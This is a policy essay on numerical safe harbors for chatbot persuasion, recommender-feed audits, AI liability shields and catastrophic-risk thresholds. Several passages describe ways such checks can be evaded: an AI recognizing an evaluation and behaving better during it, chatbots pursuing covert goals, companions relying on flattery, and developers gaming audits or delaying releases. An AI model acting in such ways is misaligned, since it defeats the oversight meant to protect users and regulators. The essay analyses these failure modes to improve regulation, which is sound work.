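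When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Accuracy may fall because the model runs out of good evidence as it adds more claims.

These results create a problem for any cap on influence, because the most effective technique, giving people a lot of information, is also what a good teacher does. They also suggest that training computation is a poor proxy for persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times more computation adds 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

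Accuracy alone would be a poor replacement, because the chatbot that described only a fund's good years would score 100 percent. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that a high accuracy score can lead users to trust a model too much and can hide flattery or one-sidedness.

### A reminder every three hours

Lawmakers have so far set much simpler numerical rules for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Under both laws, showing the message is mandatory and does not protect the company from other claims.

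There is little evidence that such reminders work, and they may be only a formality. A teenager in California who talks to a companion for two hours every night may never see the three-hour message. Knowing that the speaker is a machine is also a weak defense against its influence. Participants in Google DeepMind's finance experiments knew they were testing an AI platform, and most of those who initially disagreed with the model changed sides.

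### A specimen safe harbor based on belief change

A legislature that wanted to limit influence itself might write: "A chatbot is deemed not to manipulate its users if, in a randomized trial, it changes their average belief by no more than 5 points out of 100 compared with a control group."

The first difficulty is that the rule would have to specify which control group to use. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points compared with no persuasion, but by 3.6 points compared with a written message, so it would fail against the first control group and pass against the second.

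Chance matters too. Suppose individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people. The standard error of the measured effect is

25 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points

A model with a true effect of 6 points would then pass about 19 percent of the time. With 100 people in each group, it would pass 39 percent of the time, so companies would have a reason to run small trials. The rule could instead require 95 percent confidence that the effect is below 5 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the measured effect would have to be about 3.2 points or less, and a model with a true effect of 6 points would almost never pass.

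Even a perfectly measured effect can give the wrong answer, as three invented products show.

Suppose an AI health adviser talks to people who have stopped taking their blood pressure medicine. It explains the risks accurately, answers questions and raises their belief in the treatment by 15 points. That increase puts it outside the safe harbor, even though it manipulates nobody. A cautious hospital might treat that as a reason not to use it. The easiest way for the developer to qualify for the safe harbor would be to make the adviser less informative.

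An AI companion that agrees with whatever its users already think can pass the trial while making them more extreme. If one user moves from 70 to 80 on the scale and another moves from 30 to 20, the average change is zero. The trial also misses the main danger, which is that some users come to depend on the companion over several months.

If a general chatbot with 50 million users slightly favored one side in a referendum and moved average support by 2 points, it would be well under the cap. But if that average reflected one user in 50 switching from total opposition to total support, a million people would have changed sides. If 40 percent of the effect lasted a month, the number would still be 400,000 at that point. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success, and the cap does not account for the number of attempts.

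### Capping manipulative cues instead

Suppose the legislature protects any chatbot that uses one of the eight cues in no more than 5 percent of its replies.

The health adviser should now pass, since an accurate warning about strokes is not a manipulative appeal to fear. But an evaluator has to distinguish the two. Google DeepMind's automated judge was right on 95 percent of clear examples but only 57 percent of a set made up largely of difficult ones, and its agreement with experts was only slightly better than chance. Even its 5 percent error rate on clear examples was about as large as the proposed cap. Such a judge could misclassify an adviser's correction of a false newspaper claim as casting doubt on the media, and the developer might respond by removing useful warnings.

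A developer can get the companion to pass by removing lines that appeal to guilt, such as "I'll be so lonely if you go", and relying on flattery, which is not one of the eight cues. Adding flattery to the list would help until developers found another technique, as manufacturers did when they replaced BPA with BPS. A developer can also lower the score by splitting replies. If a companion makes one guilt-inducing remark in every ten replies, its rate is 10 percent. If each reply is split in two, the rate falls to 5 percent, though the user reads the same words.

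The referendum chatbot may not need any cues. It can present true facts that favor one side and score zero.

| Product | Cap on belief change | Cap on cues | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest health adviser | Excluded | Protected, if the judge makes few mistakes | Protected |
| Flattering companion | Protected | Protected once it avoids the listed cues | Excluded |
| Small push to 50 million users | Protected | Protected | Excluded |

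### What a combined test could cover

Requiring a product to meet both caps would not help, because it would still exclude the adviser and protect the other two. A better test would treat a large change in belief as a reason to look more closely. Under the Commission's guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the options and their risks and benefits, which a trial could check with a short quiz. If the adviser's users changed their minds and could also explain the medicine's side effects, the developer would have good evidence that it had informed them. Users who had heard only about a fund's good years would do badly on a question about its losses.

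The developer would also have to show that the chatbot had no undisclosed goal. In the policy experiments, a covert goal produced most of the effect even without any instruction to manipulate, so checking the chatbot's instructions may be more useful than counting its cues. The trial should measure how far people move in either direction, which would catch a companion that strengthens opposite views. It should also report results for vulnerable groups separately. Regulators could choose the questions and keep them secret until the trial, since the Commission warns that an AI system may learn to recognize an evaluation and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did.

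Such a test could reasonably support a rebuttable presumption for a narrow product, like a bank's investment assistant in India, if the trial used Indian customers and the decisions they face. The test would not cover dependence that develops over months of conversation.

It would not cover the referendum chatbot either. A legislature could limit the total effect by lowering the cap as the number of users grows. If the limit were 10 million points summed across all users, a chatbot with 50 million users could move them by an average of 0.2 points each. A trial would need 125,000 people in each of two groups to measure an effect that small with a standard error of 0.1 points. The total of 250,000 is more than three times the number of people who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

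## Recommender systems: when a better safety score means less harm

Measuring a chatbot's influence takes a trial with thousands of people, but a social media platform already records every post it shows and who sees it. A legislature could use those records for a safe harbor that protects a platform if harmful posts make up no more than a stated share of the posts its recommender system (the software that picks posts for each user) shows people. None of the British or EU rules described below sets such a threshold, but Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that regulators increasingly treat measurements of exposure as evidence of compliance. They also work out when such a measurement would guarantee a limit on harm.

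### What is binding and what is proposed

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risks on their services and protect users, especially children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice with specific measures. The measures are optional, but according to the UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a platform that follows all the relevant ones counts as having complied with the corresponding duties. The codes therefore provide a safe harbor based on the steps a platform takes.

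Under Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code*, a platform that tests a change to its recommender system on live users should record how many posts it identifies as illegal after a complaint, how often it displayed each one and to how many people. It should also log the test results and which version it chose. The measure sets no pass mark and doesn't require the platform to choose the safer version. It applies only to services with a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal content, and platforms assess their own risk. *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), from the campaign group the Molly Rose Foundation, says that platforms claimed a low risk for suicide and self-harm material in the vast majority of 34 assessments and a high risk in none.

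If a platform measures exposure to illegal posts by counting views only of posts that users complain about, the count can fall while real exposure rises. Suppose the current feed shows an illegal post 10,000 times and some of the people who see it complain. A redesigned feed shows the post 30,000 times, but only to people who agree with it, and nobody complains. Recorded exposure falls from 10,000 to zero while real exposure triples. A platform now gains little by doing this deliberately, but it would have a reason to if keeping the count below a set threshold brought legal protection.

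Under Ofcom's separate code for children, platforms with a medium or high risk of harmful content should filter it out of children's feeds. Further measures are still proposals. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament on November 16 that platforms should also keep suspected illegal content out of children's feeds while they assess it. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the changes would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them.

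The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to manage systemic risks, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which Burnat and Davidson cite, give non-binding advice on how to comply.

Regulators can also measure exposure by surveying users. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports that 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds in Ofcom's research had encountered harmful content within four weeks, and 35 percent of those said they had seen it while scrolling their feed. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the children's duties began. A survey depends on what children notice and remember, but a platform cannot improve the result by changing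 its own records.

### Passing the audit with the same harmful posts

Burnat and Davidson consider an auditor who uses software to give each post a score from 0 (apparently harmless) to 1 (apparently harmful). The auditor averages the scores over everything users see and accepts any platform whose average is within a published budget, such as 0.20.

A platform can often show the same post in several versions, by choosing its thumbnail, caption, translation or automatic summary, or by picking one of several near-duplicates. Suppose a post that promotes starvation diets scores 0.95 with its original caption and 0.15 with a vaguer one, although it does the same harm to the teenagers who see it. The only other post available is a harmless one about gardening, which scores 0.05.

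| What the feed shows | Average score | Harmful share | Result at a budget of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 diet post with original caption, 5/6 gardening | 0.20 | 17% | Passes |
| 1/2 diet post with original caption, 1/2 gardening | 0.50 | 50% | Fails |
| 1/2 diet post with vague caption, 1/2 gardening | 0.10 | 50% | Passes |
| Only the diet post with vague caption | 0.15 | 100% | Passes |

The platform cuts its score from 0.50 to 0.10 by changing the caption, without reducing the harm. The third feed also has a better score than the first, even though it has three times as many harmful posts. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, and it occurs because the score depends on the caption while the harm does not. Burnat and Davidson prove that a platform can manipulate any such average whenever two equivalent versions have different scores.

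### Scoring every version by the highest in its group

The proposed fix sorts posts into groups of equivalent versions and gives every version the highest score in its group. Both captions then score 0.95, so swapping them no longer changes the score. To pass, the platform has to cut the diet post to at most a sixth of the feed.

Giving every version the group's average score would also stop the swapping, but both captions would then score 0.55, and the platform could fill 30 percent of the feed with the diet post. Averaging also lowers the score of a version known to be harmful. If repaired scores must be equal across the group and no version's score may drop, the lowest score that qualifies is the group's maximum.

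The repaired score leads to a guarantee, which Burnat and Davidson call a certificate:

H ≤ M/α + η

H is the share of the feed that is truly harmful, and M is the average repaired score. The coverage, α, is the lowest repaired score of any harmful group, and η is an allowance for labeling errors. If the labels are perfect, η is zero. Every harmful post then adds at least α to the total score, so the average, M, is at least α × H. Dividing by α gives the ceiling on H, which is M/α.

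In the main example, the platform has four harmless posts and three harmful ones, and each harmful post has two versions. After the repair, every harmful version scores at least 0.85, so a platform within the 0.20 budget can fill at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5 percent, of its feed with harmful posts. Without the repair, one harmful version scores only 0.10, so the same calculation gives a limit of 0.20/0.10, or 200 percent of the feed, which rules nothing out.

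They also simulated a platform that chooses the most engaging feed it can within the budget.

| Score given to each version | Guaranteed ceiling | Harmful share in the simulation | Engagement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 200% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Group average | 42% | 14.6% | 0.68 |
| Group maximum | 23.5% | 7.4% | 0.67 |

Across 500 randomly generated sets of posts, the harmful share averaged 100 percent without the repair and 11.6 percent with it. The engagement figures are invented, so the platform's 18 percent loss in the table is not an estimate of what a real platform would lose.

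A ceiling of 23.5 percent would be far too high for a child's feed. A budget of 0.05 would lower it to 5.9 percent, but no feed could meet a stricter budget, because even the most harmless post in the example scores 0.05. A guarantee of 1 percent would need a budget of 0.0085, which even a feed with no harmful posts would fail. To certify a ceiling below 5.9 percent, the auditor needs software that gives harmless posts lower scores.

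### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The auditor has published correct groups of equivalent posts | A low-scoring harmful version may end up in a group of its own |
| The platform adds no kinds of version that the auditor did not plan for | The new version has no group to raise its score |
| The labels of what is harmful are honest, with a known limit on errors | Harmful posts count as harmless |
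| Nobody designs posts to fool the scoring software | Every version of a harmful post may score low |
| The auditor knows everything the platform showed | Sampling error adds to the uncertainty |

Grouping is hard to get right. Burnat and Davidson illustrate it with HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences for hate speech software. Four of its sentences express hatred of women with different verbs and clearly belong together. But if an auditor links posts in a chain, each nearly the same as the last, a post that glorifies starvation might end up in a group with one that warns against it. Very strict grouping can separate posts that belong together. When the researchers demanded more certainty that two posts were equivalent, one harmful pair split up, coverage fell to 0.10 and the ceiling was useless again. California faces a similar choice over whether to list bisphenols one by one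 or as a class.

The allowance for labeling errors has to hold for each version separately. If 10 of 1,000 versions labeled harmless are harmful, the average error is 1 percent, but a platform can fill its feed with those ten. In one of the paper's calculations, coverage is 0.90 and the error for any version is at most 18 percent, so the ceiling is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18 = 0.402.

Establishing an error rate below even 18 percent would take a lot of work. Burnat and Davidson suggest at least three independent annotators per version and estimate an hour of labor for a group of 20 versions. But if three annotators all agree with a label, the usual 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 63 percent. Getting the bound below 18 percent would require 16 annotators who all agree, or more than five hours of labor for the same 20 versions.

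All the tests used invented scores, even the one based on HateCheck sentences. Computer checks found no violation of the guarantee in the examples, but nobody has measured coverage or labeling error in an audit of a real platform. The researchers present the repair as a fix for one weakness in an audit, and it does fix that weakness.

The guarantee also limits average exposure, which is only a proxy for harm. Suppose 1,000 children see 100 posts each and 5 percent of the posts are harmful. Each child might see five harmful posts, or 50 children might see only harmful posts while the rest see none. The score can be the same in both cases, though the second is probably much worse. Regulators are concerned about this kind of concentration. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its feed over a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over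 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

### Comparing two users' feeds

An earlier proposal avoids labeling posts as harmful. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) considers rules that require a platform to treat two kinds of user similarly, for example by showing left- and right-leaning users similar medical advice about COVID-19. An auditor runs the platform's algorithm on two invented profiles that differ only in politics and tests whether the feeds differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor needs neither the algorithm's code nor data about real users.

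Cen and Shah prove that if two feeds pass the test and are long enough, nobody can reliably tell from a person's decisions which feed that person saw. This holds for any user and any decision, because a feed can influence decisions only through its content.

The auditor sets the tolerance by choosing how often the test may wrongly fail a compliant platform. Suppose the only thing that matters is the share of health articles that recommend a vaccine, and that share is p in one feed and p′ in the other. With m articles in each feed and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the platform fails if

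(p − p′)² / [p(1 − p)] ≥ (2/m) × 3.84

If p is 50 percent and each feed has 100 articles, the platform fails once the gap reaches about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 articles, it fails at 4.4 points. The tolerance is a level of statistical confidence, and the gap it permits shrinks as the auditor collects more data. A safe harbor would have to set the length of the feeds as well as the tolerance, or platforms would prefer short tests, as they would in a trial of belief change.

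The two methods detect different problems. A platform that fills both users' feeds with posts about starvation diets passes Cen and Shah's test, because it treats them alike. Burnat and Davidson's score would catch that but would miss a platform that shows each user harmless political posts from only one side. According to the *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), Cen and Shah's method also assumes that the pattern of posts stays the same over time. This makes it poorly suited to a feed that gradually becomes more extreme. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) adapts the test to compare a platform's feed with a baseline feed based on the user's own choices. That would catch a push toward certain content even if it affects everyone equally, provided the baseline is free of it.

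### From feeds to conversations

Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots (Ofcom, 2026). Reed Smith reports that in October Ofcom declined to recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's categories of content harmful to children, because new legislation may deal with it. An exposure score for chatbots would be an obvious candidate for such legislation, but Burnat and Davidson's guarantee depends on a finite list of posts, and a chatbot writes each reply afresh. If ten words in a reply each have two possible substitutes, that reply has 3^10, or 59,049, versions.

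An auditor could instead have a language model write 20 paraphrases of each reply and use the highest score among them. Suppose the scoring software recognizes one in five phrasings of a harmful reply, and its errors are independent. It would then miss all 20 only about 1 percent of the time. But if it also gives a high score to 2 percent of phrasings of harmless replies, a third of those replies would have at least one paraphrase with a high score. If a high score is 0.85 or more, a chatbot that gives only harmless replies would average at least 0.28 and exceed a budget of 0.20. A developer could also train its model to write in a style in which the software rarely recognizes harmful replies. If the software recognized only one phrasing in a hundred, it would miss all 20 about 82 percent of the time.

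Context is a deeper problem, because the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the conversation. "You should go through with it" is good advice for someone nervous about a job interview, but terrible for someone who has described a plan to hurt themselves. The auditor would have to group and label whole conversations, few of which are equivalent. The guarantee could still work for a bank's assistant that picks from 500 approved answers to separate questions, since this is much like picking items for a feed.

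Cen and Shah's method carries over better because it needs no list of equivalents. An auditor could ask a companion chatbot the same political questions as two invented users with opposite views. A chatbot that flatters both users would give them very different answers and fail the audit, although it could pass a cap on average belief change. The auditor would have to reduce the replies to a few measurable features, such as which side they favor, and the proof would no longer cover influence through other features. Some differences are also desirable, since a chatbot should answer a doctor differently from a twelve-year-old.

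A chatbot that nudges all its users toward the same side of a referendum would pass this comparison. To catch it, the auditor could compare the chatbot's answers with a baseline of answers it gives without its operator's hidden instructions. That would expose a goal the operator wrote into the instructions, but not one the model acquired in training.

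## Catastrophic risk: numerical limits and protection from liability

A platform shows millions of posts, so an auditor can estimate the share that are harmful. No similar record exists of catastrophes caused by AI, so a safe harbor for catastrophic risk could not be based on a count of past harm. Most liability protections that lawmakers and researchers have designed for AI developers depend instead on documents, procedures or certificates.

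### What developers must do for protection

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer in tort, the area of law that deals with compensation for injury. They usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents exist on how careful developers must be or how they share responsibility with users.

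*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one of the more ambitious liability shields. Private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, which is more than other shields require. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

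| Shield | What the developer must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Obtain a certificate from an authorized private body | Protection from tort suits over customers' misuse |
| RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Publish technical documents about the model | Protection from many civil suits when professionals use the model, unless it was reckless |
| Illinois liability bill of 2026 | Publish safety documents | Protection from liability |
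| Texas AI law, in force since January 2026 | Substantially comply with a recognized risk management framework and find the violation in its own review | A defense when the state attorney general sues |
| EU AI Act | Follow harmonized standards, which are official technical standards | A presumption that it meets the Act's duties |

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes safe harbors in states besides Texas for companies that follow practices such as the risk management framework of NIST, the federal standards institute. None of these safe harbors requires a developer to keep a measured risk below a numerical limit. A European standard could set such a limit, but there is no European standard for general-purpose models yet.

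Ball would certify whole companies because developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient body, just as European carmakers could pick the most lenient national authority when one authority's approval was valid across the EU. Ball's plan includes safeguards against bodies lowering their standards to attract developers. The protection from liability would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

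### Rewarding a procedure

Procedures have advantages where the harm is rare. A developer can complete one before releasing a model and be sure of its protection from liability, and regulators can revise a procedure more easily than a number in a statute. Ball estimates that algorithms become about 400 percent more efficient each year while computation also gets cheaper, so a capability that is expensive today may cost a tenth as much in twelve months. A numerical limit would need constant revision to keep up, as the thresholds for training computation do.

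The main objection is that a procedure can turn into box-ticking. Suppose a developer faces expected liability of $10 million a year, and a better monitoring system would cut this to $4 million at a cost of $3 million. Without a shield, the developer buys the system. If it can instead remove all its liability by publishing documents that cost $200,000 to produce, it has no financial reason to buy the system. The documents may accurately state that it has no such monitoring. A certificate is harder to obtain than a document, but it also removes the liability incentive to take any precaution that the certifier does not require.

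Some lawmakers want to widen developers' liability instead. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The law traditionally applies this standard, called strict liability, to activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would classify frontier AI, like blasting, as an "ultra-hazardous activity".

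In a summary of that bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. The first argument is strong against any liability shield that leaves the victim to prove what went wrong. But strict liability would make developers pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented, and some may withhold useful models as a result.

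A safe harbor that defines reasonable care would offer no protection under strict liability, where reasonable care is not a defense, so the legislature would have to write a separate exemption. A numerical limit would fit better with the bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the same month. That bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a number could specify what is reasonable. The bill covers both criminal and civil liability and extends to those who operate AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

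The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. But existing law has gaps. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that no one would be liable.

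Courts could close part of this gap without a new statute. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model behaves much as a human criminal would, the victim should be able to take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

A company can lose no more than it owns, no matter how strict the liability rules are. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer is worth $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability therefore deters large catastrophes less well than small accidents, which is a reason to require some precautions in advance.

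### How the law defines a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses similar figures. Anthropic's proposed federal bill also sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

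These numbers determine which dangers a developer must plan for. A developer does not get a safe harbor just because its model is likely to kill fewer than 50 people, and a disaster that kills more than 50 does not by itself mean that the developer violated SB 53.

The words "single incident" matter as much as the figures. If criminals use a model to attack 1,100 companies and each loses $1 million, the total damage is $1.1 billion. The attacks probably count as one incident if they all came through one poisoned software update, and as 1,100 small ones if the criminals broke into each company separately.

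### Expected harm as a limit

A legislature could try to limit the danger itself by capping expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year times the probability of success times the harm per success. A model would exceed a limit of $1 billion a year if it enabled 200,000 extra frauds that each cost $10,000, or if it created a 2 percent chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected harm in either case is $2 billion a year. A legislature that fears disasters more than frauds would need a separate limit for disasters.

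*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026; a different Ball proposed certification) makes this calculation for cyberattacks. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report. The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add to each if anyone could use it. Here are four of the ten.

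| Kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
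| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |

For ransomware, AI adds 5,000 attempts to the existing 50,000, and 3,000 of them succeed at a cost of $4 million each. All ten kinds together add $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues then estimate how this total changes with who has access to the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
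| Anyone, on their own computers | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent (1/67.9) of what public access allows. For a limit of $500 million, the figure is 0.74 percent.

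### How far to trust the cyber estimate

The researchers call almost all of these inputs their own illustrative estimates. They chose the ten starting figures to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the effect of vetting customers or filtering requests. If they have underestimated exposure through vetted customers by a little more than a factor of three, the $0.32 billion becomes more than $1 billion and the result reverses. They also give two estimates of how often an attack on a large company's network succeeds, 60 percent from a test and 8.4 percent from multiplying the chances at each stage, and do not resolve the discrepancy.

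The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI canceled three quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If it canceled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. The estimated harm from public access therefore stays above $1 billion even under large changes in the assumptions, including a starting figure of $100 billion instead of $500 billion.

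But that conclusion does little to distinguish a dangerous model from a safer one. By the researchers' figures, a model that never completed the simulated network attack they use as a test would still add $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. A developer therefore could not get below $1 billion by making its model worse at breaking into networks. Because even much weaker models exceed the limit when anyone can use them, it would in practice regulate access to models rather than their capability.

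The $67.9 billion yearly total also comes mostly from ordinary crime. The four most sophisticated kinds of attack, which include attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, contribute about $0.25 billion, or 0.4 percent. The $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident rather than a year of mostly small crimes, so Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference. A developer could halve its expected harm by blocking phishing and email fraud while doing nothing about the risk of a catastrophe.

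The proposed trigger for stronger safeguards depends on the simulated attack, not on the dollar figures. The UK's AI Security Institute built the test, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over an invented company's network. No model completed all 32 before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under the proposal, a developer would need stronger safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for its model's success rate is above zero.

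With the statistical method they choose, this happens as soon as the model succeeds once, so the confidence interval adds no extra caution. The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing 10 times in a row, but only an 8 percent chance of failing 50 times. Developers would prefer short tests, so the proposal requires them to fix the number of attempts in advance. It also fixes the amount of text the model may process, because models succeed more often when they can work longer.

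### Biological risk and automated research

Anterola and colleagues could not set a limit for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each, as with cyberattacks, but there are almost no modern cases from which to estimate those chances. Experts can judge them instead, but nobody can check their judgments against attacks that have never happened.

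AI models now score near the maximum on some questions about planning, but there are no agreed tests for the practical stages of the process. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the ratio of 2 that the company treats as a signal, but evaluators judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

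The difficulty of the practical stages is somewhat reassuring, because the overall chance of success cannot exceed the chance at the hardest stage. But tripling the chance at any one stage triples the overall chance, so help with planning increases the risk even if laboratory work remains hard. Anterola and colleagues also warn that automated laboratories and AI design tools are making the practical stages easier. They describe what a future limit would need to include but conclude that the evidence does not yet support setting one.

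For AI that automates AI research, one proposal uses a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of harm. Faster progress could leave society less time to prepare for every other risk, but nobody can list the ways it might cause damage. The proposed threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

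On Anthropic's index, which uses different benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Two earlier Claude models suggest a normal rate of 16.4, so progress was 2.66 times the normal rate, which is below the line. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview three months later with the same score, the calculated rate would have been about 26 points a year. A developer can therefore stay below the line by delaying a release while using the model internally, unless auditors can see when the model finished training.

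The factor of five, which comes from OpenAI's framework, is also lenient. Anthropic's threshold is double the expected rate. The two allow the same twelve months of extra progress if OpenAI's applies for three months (4 × 3) and Anthropic's for a year (1 × 12). But a company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without crossing the shared threshold. The 2.66 for Mythos Preview was already more than double, but it covered only four months, and Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

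### Why nuclear and aviation targets work better

Regulators in other industries use numerical limits on the risk of catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for a reactor is serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. American and European regulators generally require that a failure likely to destroy a large passenger aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

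Engineers measure how often an aircraft's parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often several will fail together. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is far longer than anyone tests an aircraft. But the failures may not be independent. In 1989, fragments from one broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10 over Iowa. Investigators traced the cause, and engineers could then correct both the design and the calculation.

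The nuclear industry can also compare its estimates with experience. Reactors around the world have operated for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of reactor operation, a higher rate than the American benchmark. The comparison mixes old and new designs, but it shows that a target can be tested against real failures.

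AI developers do not yet have decades of failure records, as aircraft makers do, to support an estimate of how often their safeguards will all fail together. They can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but that rate can change as attackers adapt and the model is updated every few months. Suppose a model's training, its input filter and its monitoring system each miss one dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three. If a rewording that gets past one usually gets past the others, the figure could be close to one in 100.

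### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading developers have published frameworks in which certain capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR compared twelve such policies in 2025 and found that nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Anterola and colleagues compiled the wording of the three main companies' thresholds as of July 2026.

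| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None since February 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: attacks hardened targets without human help |
| Biological weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does the work unaided |
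| Automated AI research | Double the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Only the thresholds for AI research contain numbers. The others rely on standards such as "severe scale" and "meaningful" help. The company that wrote the thresholds also judges whether its model has crossed them. Anthropic has acknowledged that its upper biological threshold, read literally, would already cover many models, and that it will probably revise the wording.

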